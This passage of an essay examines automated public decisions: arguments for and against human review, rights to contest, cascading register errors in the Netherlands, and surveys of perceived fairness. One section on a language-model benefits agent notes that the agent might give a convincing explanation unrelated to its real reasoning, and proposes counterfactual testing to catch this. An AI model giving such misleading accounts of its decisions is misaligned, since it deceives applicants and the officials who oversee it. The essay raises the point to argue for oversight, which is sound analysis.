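2. A program can't accept consequences, because it has no job, money or reputation to lose.
3. So a human must make the decision.

This conclusion goes too far. A restaurant owner is responsible for food poisoning even if someone else cooked the meal, and a Swedish municipal committee remains responsible for decisions it delegates to software. Requiring a human signature can even weaken responsibility because, as Green warned, the clerk may then take the blame.

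Coglianese and Lai argue in *Assessing Automated Administration* (2022) that automation may make government more accountable, because designers have to state an algorithm's objective with mathematical precision. That precision does help people find out what a program is for. But Gothenburg's program measured distance precisely, using an unlawful method, and parents still couldn't hold anyone accountable for it.

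Defenders of human decisions can also point out that responsibility may exist only on paper, as it did for the Danish managers who thought their IT department was responsible. The best version of the argument therefore requires a named official who doesn't need to read every file but understands the program, can stop it and has to repair the damage if it goes wrong.

### The case against a general requirement

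The case against requiring a human begins with the flaws of human officials. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022), Coglianese and Lai describe human thinking and government procedures as algorithms too, and argue that these are also opaque, biased and hard to hold to account. A city should therefore judge a program by whether it would do better than the current staff, not by whether it is perfect. If a program would treat people better at some tasks, requiring a human for every task will make some people worse off.

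Coglianese and Lai list many human failings. People forget things, get tired, favour evidence that supports what they already believe, and judge others by race and gender without realising it. Groups add other problems, such as pressure to agree. In the United States, a person's chance of getting disability benefits varies markedly depending on which official decides the claim. Coglianese and Lai also cite research suggesting that an algorithm could reduce the number of people jailed before trial by up to 42 per cent without increasing crime.

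Huq adds an example of what can happen when people regain discretion. US federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines, a simple written algorithm, until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities also rose sharply.

These examples are a good reason to distrust officials' intuition, but a weaker reason to trust a particular program. The bail research concerns predictions, and people tend to do better with facts they can look up, as the staff in Allegheny County did. Officials' habits can also end up in the software, as critics of Trelleborg's program feared. Coglianese and Lai take this into account and recommend deciding case by case, automating a task only if the goal is clear, the data are good and tests show an improvement.

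Another objection to requiring a human is delay. The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), a short essay by the same two scholars, mentions a backlog of as many as 35 million tax returns that the US tax agency planned to clear by hiring up to 10,000 people. A city can hurt people just by making them wait, even when nobody disputes their applications.

Suppose software decides 1,000 applications for rent support on the day they arrive. It correctly approves 800 and refuses 200, 20 of them wrongly. All 20 object, and each objection takes 60 days. If officials reviewed the cases first, this would add ten days and catch 15 of the 20 mistakes. The total wait for the 820 people who qualify would be:

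| Arrangement | Days of waiting |
|---|---|
| No prior review | 1,200 |
| Prior review of refusals only | 500 |
| Prior review of every application | 8,500 |

In this example, reviewing every decision makes the wait much longer, while reviewing only refusals shortens it. Delay is therefore a strong argument against requiring a human to check every decision, but a weak one against requiring a check on refusals.

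Some applicants would also rather not plead before an official. Huq describes the indignity of having a powerful stranger examine one's flaws, perhaps hurriedly or with dislike. The mother in Rotterdam whose toothbrushes an investigator counted probably felt this indignity. An impersonal program might spare people on welfare some of the shame. Coglianese makes a similar argument in *A Right to a Better Decision*, a review of Huq's article in The Regulatory Review. He adds that eBay customers who use its automated dispute system are apparently more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute.

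But Huq offers this as a plausible assumption, not as a finding about welfare applicants, and what people prefer in a dispute over a parcel is a poor guide to what they prefer when they could lose their rent money. If people's preferences differ, a city could let them choose between a human and software, but that choice could become a privilege. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for arrangements in which elites get human attention and everyone else gets software, with examples from legal services and social media moderation. To prevent this, the city would have to keep the human option free and reasonably quick.

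Finally, review takes staff time. An official who confirms 100 routine approvals can't spend that time with a family whose case is complicated. Huq would also use scarce time to test the whole system, since correcting one program can help thousands of people. This is a good argument against routine checks of simple cases. It also supports human attention for hard cases, provided the city actually moves staff to them.

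### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq tests his view on the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Most readers will conclude that everyone needs such a person to check their case.

Huq draws a different conclusion because people whom the program correctly refused could also use a right to human review, and reviewers can't always tell them from people it wrongly refused. In *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, his version for general readers in Psyche, he imagines wealthy parents who object to their children's deservedly low grades and persuade a human to raise them.

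The effect of human review depends on who objects. Suppose a program refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly. Only 20 of the 50 object, along with 200 of the people who were rightly refused. A reviewer overturns 16 of the 20 wrong refusals (80 per cent), but also 20 of the 200 right ones (10 per cent). The number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to 54.

Huq would therefore give people a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision". The program would have to use sound data, meet professional standards and respect due process, privacy and equality. He admits that these conditions need more work. He excludes decisions with an ethical component, which he thinks machines can't make well, and decisions for which there isn't enough data. These are large exceptions for a city. Whether a welfare applicant's unusual expense is "reasonable", for instance, is partly an ethical question.

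His warning about objections is sound, but a count of mistakes gives each one the same weight. The 20 wrong approvals cost the city some money, while the 16 corrections may keep people from losing their homes. School places would be different, because an objection that wrongly succeeds keeps another child out. The city could also improve the result by helping more of the other 30 people to object.

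A right to a good system also leaves out a way for people to challenge its mistakes. Huq compares the program's remaining errors with criminal trials, where society accepts that courts will convict some innocent people. But those courts also allow appeals. A well-calibrated program could still make a mistake about someone like Taylor, who would take little comfort in its excellent average.

### Two positions in between

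Danielle Citron, an American law professor, looked for a compromise in *Technological Due Process* (2008). She accepted that agencies would automate but wanted to rebuild the safeguards lost to automation. She recommended that programs record the facts and rules behind each decision so that people get proper notice, and that officials who hear appeals learn about automation bias and explain why they rely on the computer's findings. She also wanted agencies to open their code to the public, test it, and leave decisions that need discretion to people.

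*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes giving individuals a right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. This would add to American proposals, which mostly regulate AI systems as a whole and in advance. The paper classifies rights to contest by whether the procedure is detailed or left open, and by whether the law guarantees only a procedure or also specifies when the person should win. A right to a reply within 14 days would help Nora little if the city could repeat its refusal. She would gain much more if the law also required the city to count wages in the month when she earned them.

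Neither proposal requires an official to review each case before the decision, and both combine well with Huq's demand for testing. Individual rights still work badly when one person's result depends on everyone else's, as with the school places in Gothenburg. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes that groups as well as individuals should be able to contest AI systems. Under that proposal, a group of parents could have challenged the distance rule itself.

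Whether review on objection is good enough depends on which of the four arguments one accepts:

| Argument | Is review on objection enough? |
|---|---|
| Exceptions | Yes, for people who realise they have a case, if the reviewer has discretion |
| Reasons | Yes, if the first letter already gives the facts and the rule, since people need them in order to object |
| Respect | Only partly, because the machine's judgement stands for everyone who stays silent |
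| Responsibility | No, because somebody must also answer for mistakes that nobody reports |

The main weakness is that some people won't object, especially those who are ill or ashamed. A city can reduce the problem by asking in the letter whether last month was unusual, and by not stopping anyone's payments until the deadline for objecting has passed.

### An accurate program that cannot hear a plea

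Suppose a program awards emergency housing grants. It misapplies the law in one of every 1,000 cases, while the best officials misapply it in 20. The law requires applicants to have lived in the city for six months. Ines is three days short because she spent the spring elsewhere, nursing her dying father. The program refuses her a grant, and because the law requires this, the refusal doesn't count as a mistake.

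The program's accuracy doesn't help Ines, because she needs an exception. But giving all 1,000 cases back to officials would cause 19 more mistakes, mostly for people who never hear about Ines. The better solution is to keep the program and let an official with discretion hear pleas afterwards. Even if the official heard 50 pleas and got 2 of them wrong, there would be 3 mistakes in total, compared with 20 if officials decided every case.

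Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's principle might still count against letting the program decide first. But anyone who accepts the principle has to explain to 19 people why they should be worse off because of it. That seems too much to ask of them for a housing grant, although it might not be for a decision to put someone in prison.

### A kind official who favours people like herself

Greta decides whether to waive charges for people who pay their city taxes late. She hears 100 pleas from people with a background like hers and 100 equally good ones from recent immigrants. She waives the charge for 40 people in the first group and 20 in the second. She finds it easier to imagine herself in the lives of people in the first group, though she isn't hostile to anyone.

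If the city took away Greta's discretion, 60 people would lose and no immigrant would gain, which is a reason not to rush to abolish mercy. But she is using public power, and the immigrants can fairly complain that the same excuse counts for half as much when they give it. Their complaint would be even stronger if she were handing out something scarce, like the Boston housing staff who favoured some applicants over others.

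Greta's case is a problem for the argument from role-reversibility, which says that the thought "there but for the grace of God go I" makes judges humane. That thought comes most easily when the other person resembles the judge. Huq also objects that nobody has a right to mercy, so a hope for mercy can't support a right to a human decision-maker.

The city could make Greta record her reasons. It could then compare the two groups and turn common excuses into a published rule. If a death in the family always cancels the charge, everyone who has suffered one can claim the waiver. But people are then entitled to the waiver, so by Brennan-Marquez's definition it is justice and no longer mercy. Most people who owe the city money would be better off with such a rule.

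### A program that converses, explains and makes exceptions

Suppose Nora's city now uses a language-model agent. The agent asks her why last month was unusual, reads her payslip, counts the €40 in the right month and explains the result. It can also grant exceptions for hardship.

The argument from exceptions is much weaker here, because it depends on a program considering only what somebody foresaw. The agent might still treat two identical stories differently, or applicants might learn which phrases persuade it. Officials have the same weaknesses, so the city would have to compare the agent's exceptions with those of careful officials. People whose stories the agent misunderstands would still need someone else to turn to.

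The argument from reasons holds only if the agent's explanations are false or it can't really reconsider. A language model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached the result, and so can an official. But the city can test the agent by changing the date on the payslip and running the case again several times. If the agent gives the same answer whatever the date, the late wages weren't its real reason. The city can't run this test on an official who has already seen the file.

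The argument from respect is unaffected, since it never depended on what machines could do. The agent still can't be cold or short of money. If it forgives a debt, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would presumably say this only looks like mercy. But their principle becomes harder to apply. *The right to human decision* warns that combining human and AI decision-makers will blur the line between them. If an official signs the agent's draft after a few questions, it isn't obvious which of them has judged Nora.

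The argument from responsibility becomes more important when the decision is made by an agent with discretion. An investigator can trace a rule-based program's bad result to a line somebody wrote, but an agent can refuse Nora for a reason nobody chose. The official in charge therefore has to limit what the agent may refuse, keep records of its conversations, and be able to reopen every similar case when one turns out to be wrong.

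## How city life changes when software decides

Residents rarely see the program that decides about them. They notice the timing of a decision, whether they can talk to someone about it and how hard it is to undo. The table compares the main systems from the residents' point of view, including Dutch parking, where a person confirms each fine.

| System | What triggers the decision | Gives or takes? | When the resident learns of it | Where to reach a person | Can the city undo a mistake? |
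|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare in Trelleborg | A monthly application | Gives or refuses money | By text message and email once the software has decided | City Hall help desk, or a caseworker on appeal | Yes, but perhaps after the rent is due |
| School places in Gothenburg | The yearly allocation | Gives a place, but may keep another child out | When all the letters go out together | School authority or national appeals board | Only partly, because other children hold the places |
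| Dutch parking fines | A scan by a camera car | Takes money | Often days later, by post or digital mail | By objecting, sometimes to the contractor that issued the fine | Yes, if the driver objects |
| Chinese health codes | Travel, contacts, symptoms or a missed test | Allows or bars entry | When the colour changes, or at the gate | Helpline or neighbourhood office | The colour can change in seconds, but the lost days are gone |
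| Instant approvals | An application, or an expiry date in Abu Dhabi | Gives a permit | Within seconds or minutes | A counter or the ordinary permit office | Yes, but withdrawing a permit can hurt its owner |

With parking fines and health codes, the city acts without a request from the resident. Unlike an applicant, who knows to expect a decision, the resident may already be losing money or missing work before learning that one was made.

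### From occasional to constant enforcement

Parking officers on foot check some cars some of the time, while a camera car can check far more and return every day. Enforcement of Dutch speed limits went through this change earlier. Widlak (2018), in *Deep dive in de digitale kooi* ("Deep dive into the digital cage"), put the rate at one driver flashed every 17 seconds, or nearly 1.9 million flashes a year. Arjan Widlak directs the Kafka Brigade, a Dutch foundation that investigates bureaucratic failures.

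Automated enforcement can make an old penalty much harsher. Tom, an invented driver, parks on the same paid street 220 days a year and forgets to pay on four of them. If an officer checks the street one day in 20, he can expect a fine about once every five years. If a camera car passes every day, he gets four a year. At €78.80 each, his average yearly cost rises from about €16 to €315, although neither the rule nor the fine has changed. The fine would have to fall to about €4 for Tom to pay the same as before.

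The Dutch charge officially covers the cost of enforcement, which is a good reason to lower it if automation makes each fine cheaper to issue.

Fines depend less on luck when enforcement is constant. Under occasional checks, two drivers who never pay for parking can get very different fines, and an officer can choose which street to walk down. Drivers who always pay also benefit from constant enforcement if fewer people take up spaces for free. However, a forgetful driver like Tom can't change his behaviour as easily as someone who deliberately avoids paying. The Dutch figures don't show how many fines went to each kind of driver.

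Welfare recipients also face more frequent checks, though not always more paperwork. Trelleborg's program checks every repeat application against official registers, while staff at first made only spot checks.

### The clerk who could overlook a small fault

Before 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning. Ranchordás (2022) argues in *Empathy in the Digital Administrative State* that governments are losing this ability to forgive as they automate. People often make mistakes on official forms because the language is complicated and the deadlines are short. Officials sometimes used to overlook a first mistake.

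Ranchordás uses "empathy" to mean the ability to understand a situation from several perspectives, which doesn't require an official to feel anything. She wants governments to use it before a decision, when they choose whether to automate a service and how to design its forms, and again afterwards, by gathering facts the program missed and forgiving some honest mistakes. For example, if a tenant reported a new job ten days late, an official would find out why before the city imposed a penalty. But Ranchordás doesn't want regular exceptions or a separate kind of justice for each person, so she asks for less than people who defend broad discretion.

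A city could also build leniency into its software, for example by sending a warning instead of a fine for anyone's first unpaid parking session in three years. This would be fairer than relying on an attendant who lets off the drivers he likes, but it would cover only the faults somebody had foreseen. *The Digital Cage* (Widlak, 2018), a summary of a book by Widlak and Rik Peeters, describes a Dutch woman called Saskia who had to have her stolen car inspected. She couldn't bring it in, so the government kept fining her and she got into debt. A clerk would have seen the problem at once, though not every clerk has the power to stop a fine.

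Ranchordás's main evidence comes from state and national governments rather than cities. Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud had an error rate of 93 per cent over nearly two years. In the Netherlands, the tax authorities wrongly labelled 26,000 families as fraudsters and punished some severely for oversights such as not reporting a small change in income. These cases show how much harm a government can do when it treats mistakes as fraud, but they don't show how often officials used to forgive such mistakes.

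In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese warns against overstating how much empathy officials show, but agrees that an automated government might show less. A good test would be to count how often a city's staff waived penalties in the years before and after the city automated them.

### Finding and proving the mistake

When software takes a wrong figure from another organisation's register, the resident has to find out where it came from before getting it corrected. A clerk filling in the form with the resident can correct the figure on the spot.

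In a note for the Eerste Kamer (2021), the Dutch Senate, Widlak wrote that the law sometimes requires citizens to prove such errors, and that in practice they always have to. "Always" goes too far, since Gothenburg looked for some of its misplaced children without waiting for their parents to complain. But Widlak also points out that getting the records can cost money and often takes longer than the period for objecting. Someone with six weeks to object might not get the record that proves the mistake until week eight. A city could prevent this by pausing the deadline until the records arrive.

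Widlak also wants every decision to state which data it used, which organisation supplied them and when. Marta, the invented applicant whose former partner was still registered at her address, would have spotted the mistake immediately from a line reading "two adults, population register, 3 June".

The problem is older than most of the systems in the table. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *The Dutch digital infrastructure part 2*, the government's scientific council reported in 2011 that the state assumed its registers were reliable, ignored their margins of error and left citizens to deal with the consequences.

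### One wrong record, many services

Dutch municipalities maintain the national population register, and hundreds of public bodies rely on it. *The digital cage* (Peeters and Widlak, 2018) examines how this arrangement can shut people out of services. The title adapts the sociologist Max Weber's "iron cage" of rules and procedures that individuals cannot control. In a digital cage, data systems and algorithms take over part of their role.

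Nouws, Janssen and Dobbe (2022), in *Dismantling Digital Cages*, summarise one of the study's cases, in which the authorities registered a woman's car incorrectly and she ended up with large, mistaken tax debts to several public bodies. Nobody had told her about the registration, and she couldn't find out who had made the mistake or who could correct it.

An entry in the population register can do even more damage. Esther, another person in the book, travelled abroad so often for work that she lost almost everything, from her parking permit to her right to vote. A notice by Gemeente Zwolle (2026), the city government of Zwolle, shows how such losses spread. When the city removes residents from the register because it believes they have left the country, it informs the tax authorities, benefit offices, pension funds and health insurers. The city asks anyone who finds their name on the list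 to contact it, but someone who still lives in Zwolle and has missed its letters is unlikely to read the notice.

Widlak calls this a snowball effect and stresses that it works in only one direction. If the city restores the record, the other organisations don't automatically reverse their decisions, so the resident has to approach each of them. Suppose an error in Marta's address record has also led three offices to stop her housing benefit, childcare subsidy and tax discount. The city takes four weeks to correct the record, and each office then needs six weeks to reconsider. If she can apply to all three at once, she waits ten weeks in total, but if each office requires the previous one's decision first, she waits 22. Widlak proposes a rule that no organisation may automate a decision without also automating its correction.

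An accurate record can also lead to a wrong decision. *We are not our data* (2026), by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, gives the example of income, which includes only salary for one organisation but also benefits for another. An office that uses a figure based on the wrong definition may reject someone who qualifies. Reporting the problem may not help, because the organisation that keeps the register may check the figure against its own definition and find nothing wrong, and the office then has to keep using it.

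*Administrative exclusion in the infrastructure-level bureaucracy* (Peeters and Widlak, 2023), a later study of the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, argues that exchanging data can leave organisations unable to understand the reasoning behind their own decisions. This extends Bovens and Zouridis's account, in which discretion moved from counter staff to the people who designed an agency's software. When several agencies feed each other data, each group of designers may understand only part of the chain.

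Nouws and colleagues looked for the causes in how public bodies design these systems. They observed ten meetings of a Dutch consortium that included five municipalities, and interviewed four project leaders. They found that design work focused narrowly on the technology and neglected the values and laws behind it, and that systems were treated as finished once built. The sample is small, and the consortium was trying to improve public control of algorithms, so organisations less interested in that goal may do worse.

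Governments do fix some of these traps. Since a court ruling in 2017, Dutch vehicle owners can have a registration ended retroactively if it is certain that the vehicle no longer exists. This may not help people whose cars were stolen, since they often can't know what happened to the car. In an answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, a minister considered the situation of one woman with a long-running registration problem exceptional. Case studies can show how an error spreads, but not whether the minister is right about how rare such situations are.

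### Requests without a visit

Sharing records also saves most people some trouble. Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, reports that wider use of the population register reduced administrative burdens by about €125 million between 2014 and 2018, because residents had fewer details to look up and retype. That is about €7 for each of 17 million people. One family could lose €7,000 through a wrongly stopped benefit, as much as 1,000 people gain. This is a good reason for the government to spend part of its own savings on correcting errors quickly.

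Automation also shortens the wait for some permits, as it did for solar panels in American cities. Online services suit people who work during office hours or find it hard to travel.

Some people prefer not to deal with an official at all. In his note for the Eerste Kamer, Widlak acknowledged that automation can treat people more equally. If an unpleasant person applies at five past five, the application is handled as promptly as anyone else's, whereas a clerk might have left it until morning.

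But people who do need a visit may find it harder to arrange one. During the pandemic, Widlak wrote, Dutch residents needed an online appointment to go to the counter. Those who couldn't make one couldn't apply, so the legal deadline for a decision never started.

A visit can also reveal a problem that the resident doesn't know about. In *Verslag van een klantreis* ("Report of a customer journey"), Zuurmond (2018), then Amsterdam's ombudsman, describes how his office helped a man called Armin get a postal address from the city. The usual wait for an appointment was two weeks, but one of Zuurmond's staff arranged an urgent one. At the counter, they learned that the city had removed Armin from the register as "destination unknown". Armin had earlier been too ashamed to complete his application. Zuurmond thought that officials would notice when someone needed help if they asked more questions.

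### Who bears more of the burden?

The burden falls most heavily on people whose records are often wrong or who struggle to correct them. *The Illusion of an Automated German Census* (2026) cites a test for the 2011 census in which 4 per cent of households on social security benefits had an incorrect address. At that rate, a city with 10,000 such households would have 400 wrong addresses, and some of these households might never receive a letter telling them about a refusal. The figure is old, but very little has been published on how accurate the personal details in government registers are.

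Ranchordás counts temporary difficulties as a form of vulnerability. Someone who is blind may always need a different form, while someone whose partner has just died may need help for only a few months. Both are more likely to miss a deadline or fail to apply for money they are entitled to. A city that offers help only for a list of permanent disabilities will miss the bereaved person.

Interviews and group discussions show how people experience this burden. *Struggling With Digital Administrative Burdens* found that most of the people it studied, who were recovering from mental illness in Finland, considered themselves exceptional cases. One believed that officials kept asking for information because they suspected cheating. *Thief or Toddler* (2025), a study of unemployed people on benefits in the Netherlands, found that data-driven systems placed emotional and administrative burdens on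 them and were inefficient and expensive for municipalities. The AUTO-WELF researchers found that some people welcomed digital self-service, but many, including the most disadvantaged, found it burdensome and lost trust in welfare institutions.

These findings don't show what share of residents is affected, and software isn't the only cause of residents' difficulties. Kersing (2026), in a thesis on Dutch municipal welfare, quotes a benefit recipient, Mrs Ceylan, who compared welfare to a trap that people leave more damaged than they entered it. She blamed the way civil servants carried out the law, and she wanted to see everything the municipality had recorded about her, including its notes. Access to those records might have helped her more than further contact with the same officials.

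### What residents think of automated decisions

People usually rate an automated decision as less fair than the same decision by a person, but the reasons people are given can matter more than who decided. Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested this in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* with 4,250 people in Germany, selected to match the population aged 18 to 69 by age, gender and education. Each participant read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move near his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place and a student applying for a master's degree.

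Half the participants saw decisions signed by an official, and half saw decisions described as fully automated. The researchers also varied the reasons given in the letters. Participants then rated how fair the outcome and the applicant's treatment were, each from 1 to 7.

Across all three situations, the automated decisions scored 0.42 points lower. Daycare, the only one of the three that local government decided, had the most persistent gap:

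| Reason the mother received for the refusal | How much higher the human decision scored |
|---|---|
| None | 0.63 points |
| The city followed "the applicable regulations" | 0.81 points |
| The general criteria for allocating places | 0.51 points |
| She might have got a place if she had considered daycare further away | 0.36 points |
| The centres she chose had no places left | 0.26 points |

Specific reasons improved the ratings of both human and automated decisions, but they helped the automated ones more. For the asylum seeker and the student, the gap between the two was no longer statistically significant. An automated decision with a specific reason scored about 0.6 points higher than an unexplained decision by a person. A city that can't afford to have officials make every decision could therefore gain a lot of goodwill by giving specific reasons in its letters.

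Acceptance also depends on the task. Henning and Langenbach cite earlier studies in which people sometimes preferred automation to a purely human decision, including Miller and Keiser (2021) on traffic control, Marcinkowski and colleagues (2020) on university admissions and Araujo and colleagues (2020) on law enforcement. Perhaps people who expect an official to be biased prefer a machine. But Henning and Langenbach found no such preference for university admissions, so acceptance may depend on the details of the case as well as the task.

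More human oversight seems to make automated public decisions feel fairer. Henning and Langenbach cite a 2023 experiment by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach that found this effect, and a 2022 study by Chen and colleagues that found the same for a right to be heard. These findings don't show that the oversight corrected any mistakes, and a nominal review might reassure residents as much as a careful one.

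Specific reasons carry the same risk. Participants in the German experiment judged other people's cases and had no way to check whether the reasons were true. A letter telling a family in Gothenburg that their child had got the nearest school might have seemed fair to someone who didn't know about the river. Parents rated the daycare decisions slightly lower than people without children did, whether a person or a program had decided, so people with more at stake may also be harder to satisfy.

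### Is city life becoming colder or less free?

Critics often use stronger terms for these changes, such as "digital cage" and "algocracy". Vinge and Fjaestad discuss algocracy in connection with the experience of being stuck in a system that nobody can explain. These terms describe some people's experiences well, but they aren't evidence that life in a whole city has changed.

If city life were becoming colder, residents would presumably have fewer helpful conversations with officials or feel less respected. The German fairness ratings come close to measuring whether people feel respected, but they concern single letters about strangers. To measure the effect on a city, researchers would have to survey the same residents before and after the city automated a service, and compare them with residents of a similar city that hadn't. Automation could also increase human contact for people on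 welfare, if software handled the forms and caseworkers spent the time they saved with clients.

Whether people are less free depends on what they have lost. Tom, the forgetful driver, can no longer get away with not paying, which the law never entitled him to do. He may still resent having to be careful every day, and a city could reasonably allow for a few lapses. People in Hangzhou with wrong red codes lost something more important, because they had every right to take the subway. Esther lost her vote because she travelled so much for work. A city could measure such losses by counting the residents who lost something they were entitled to because of a wrong record or rule, and recording how long they waited to get it back.
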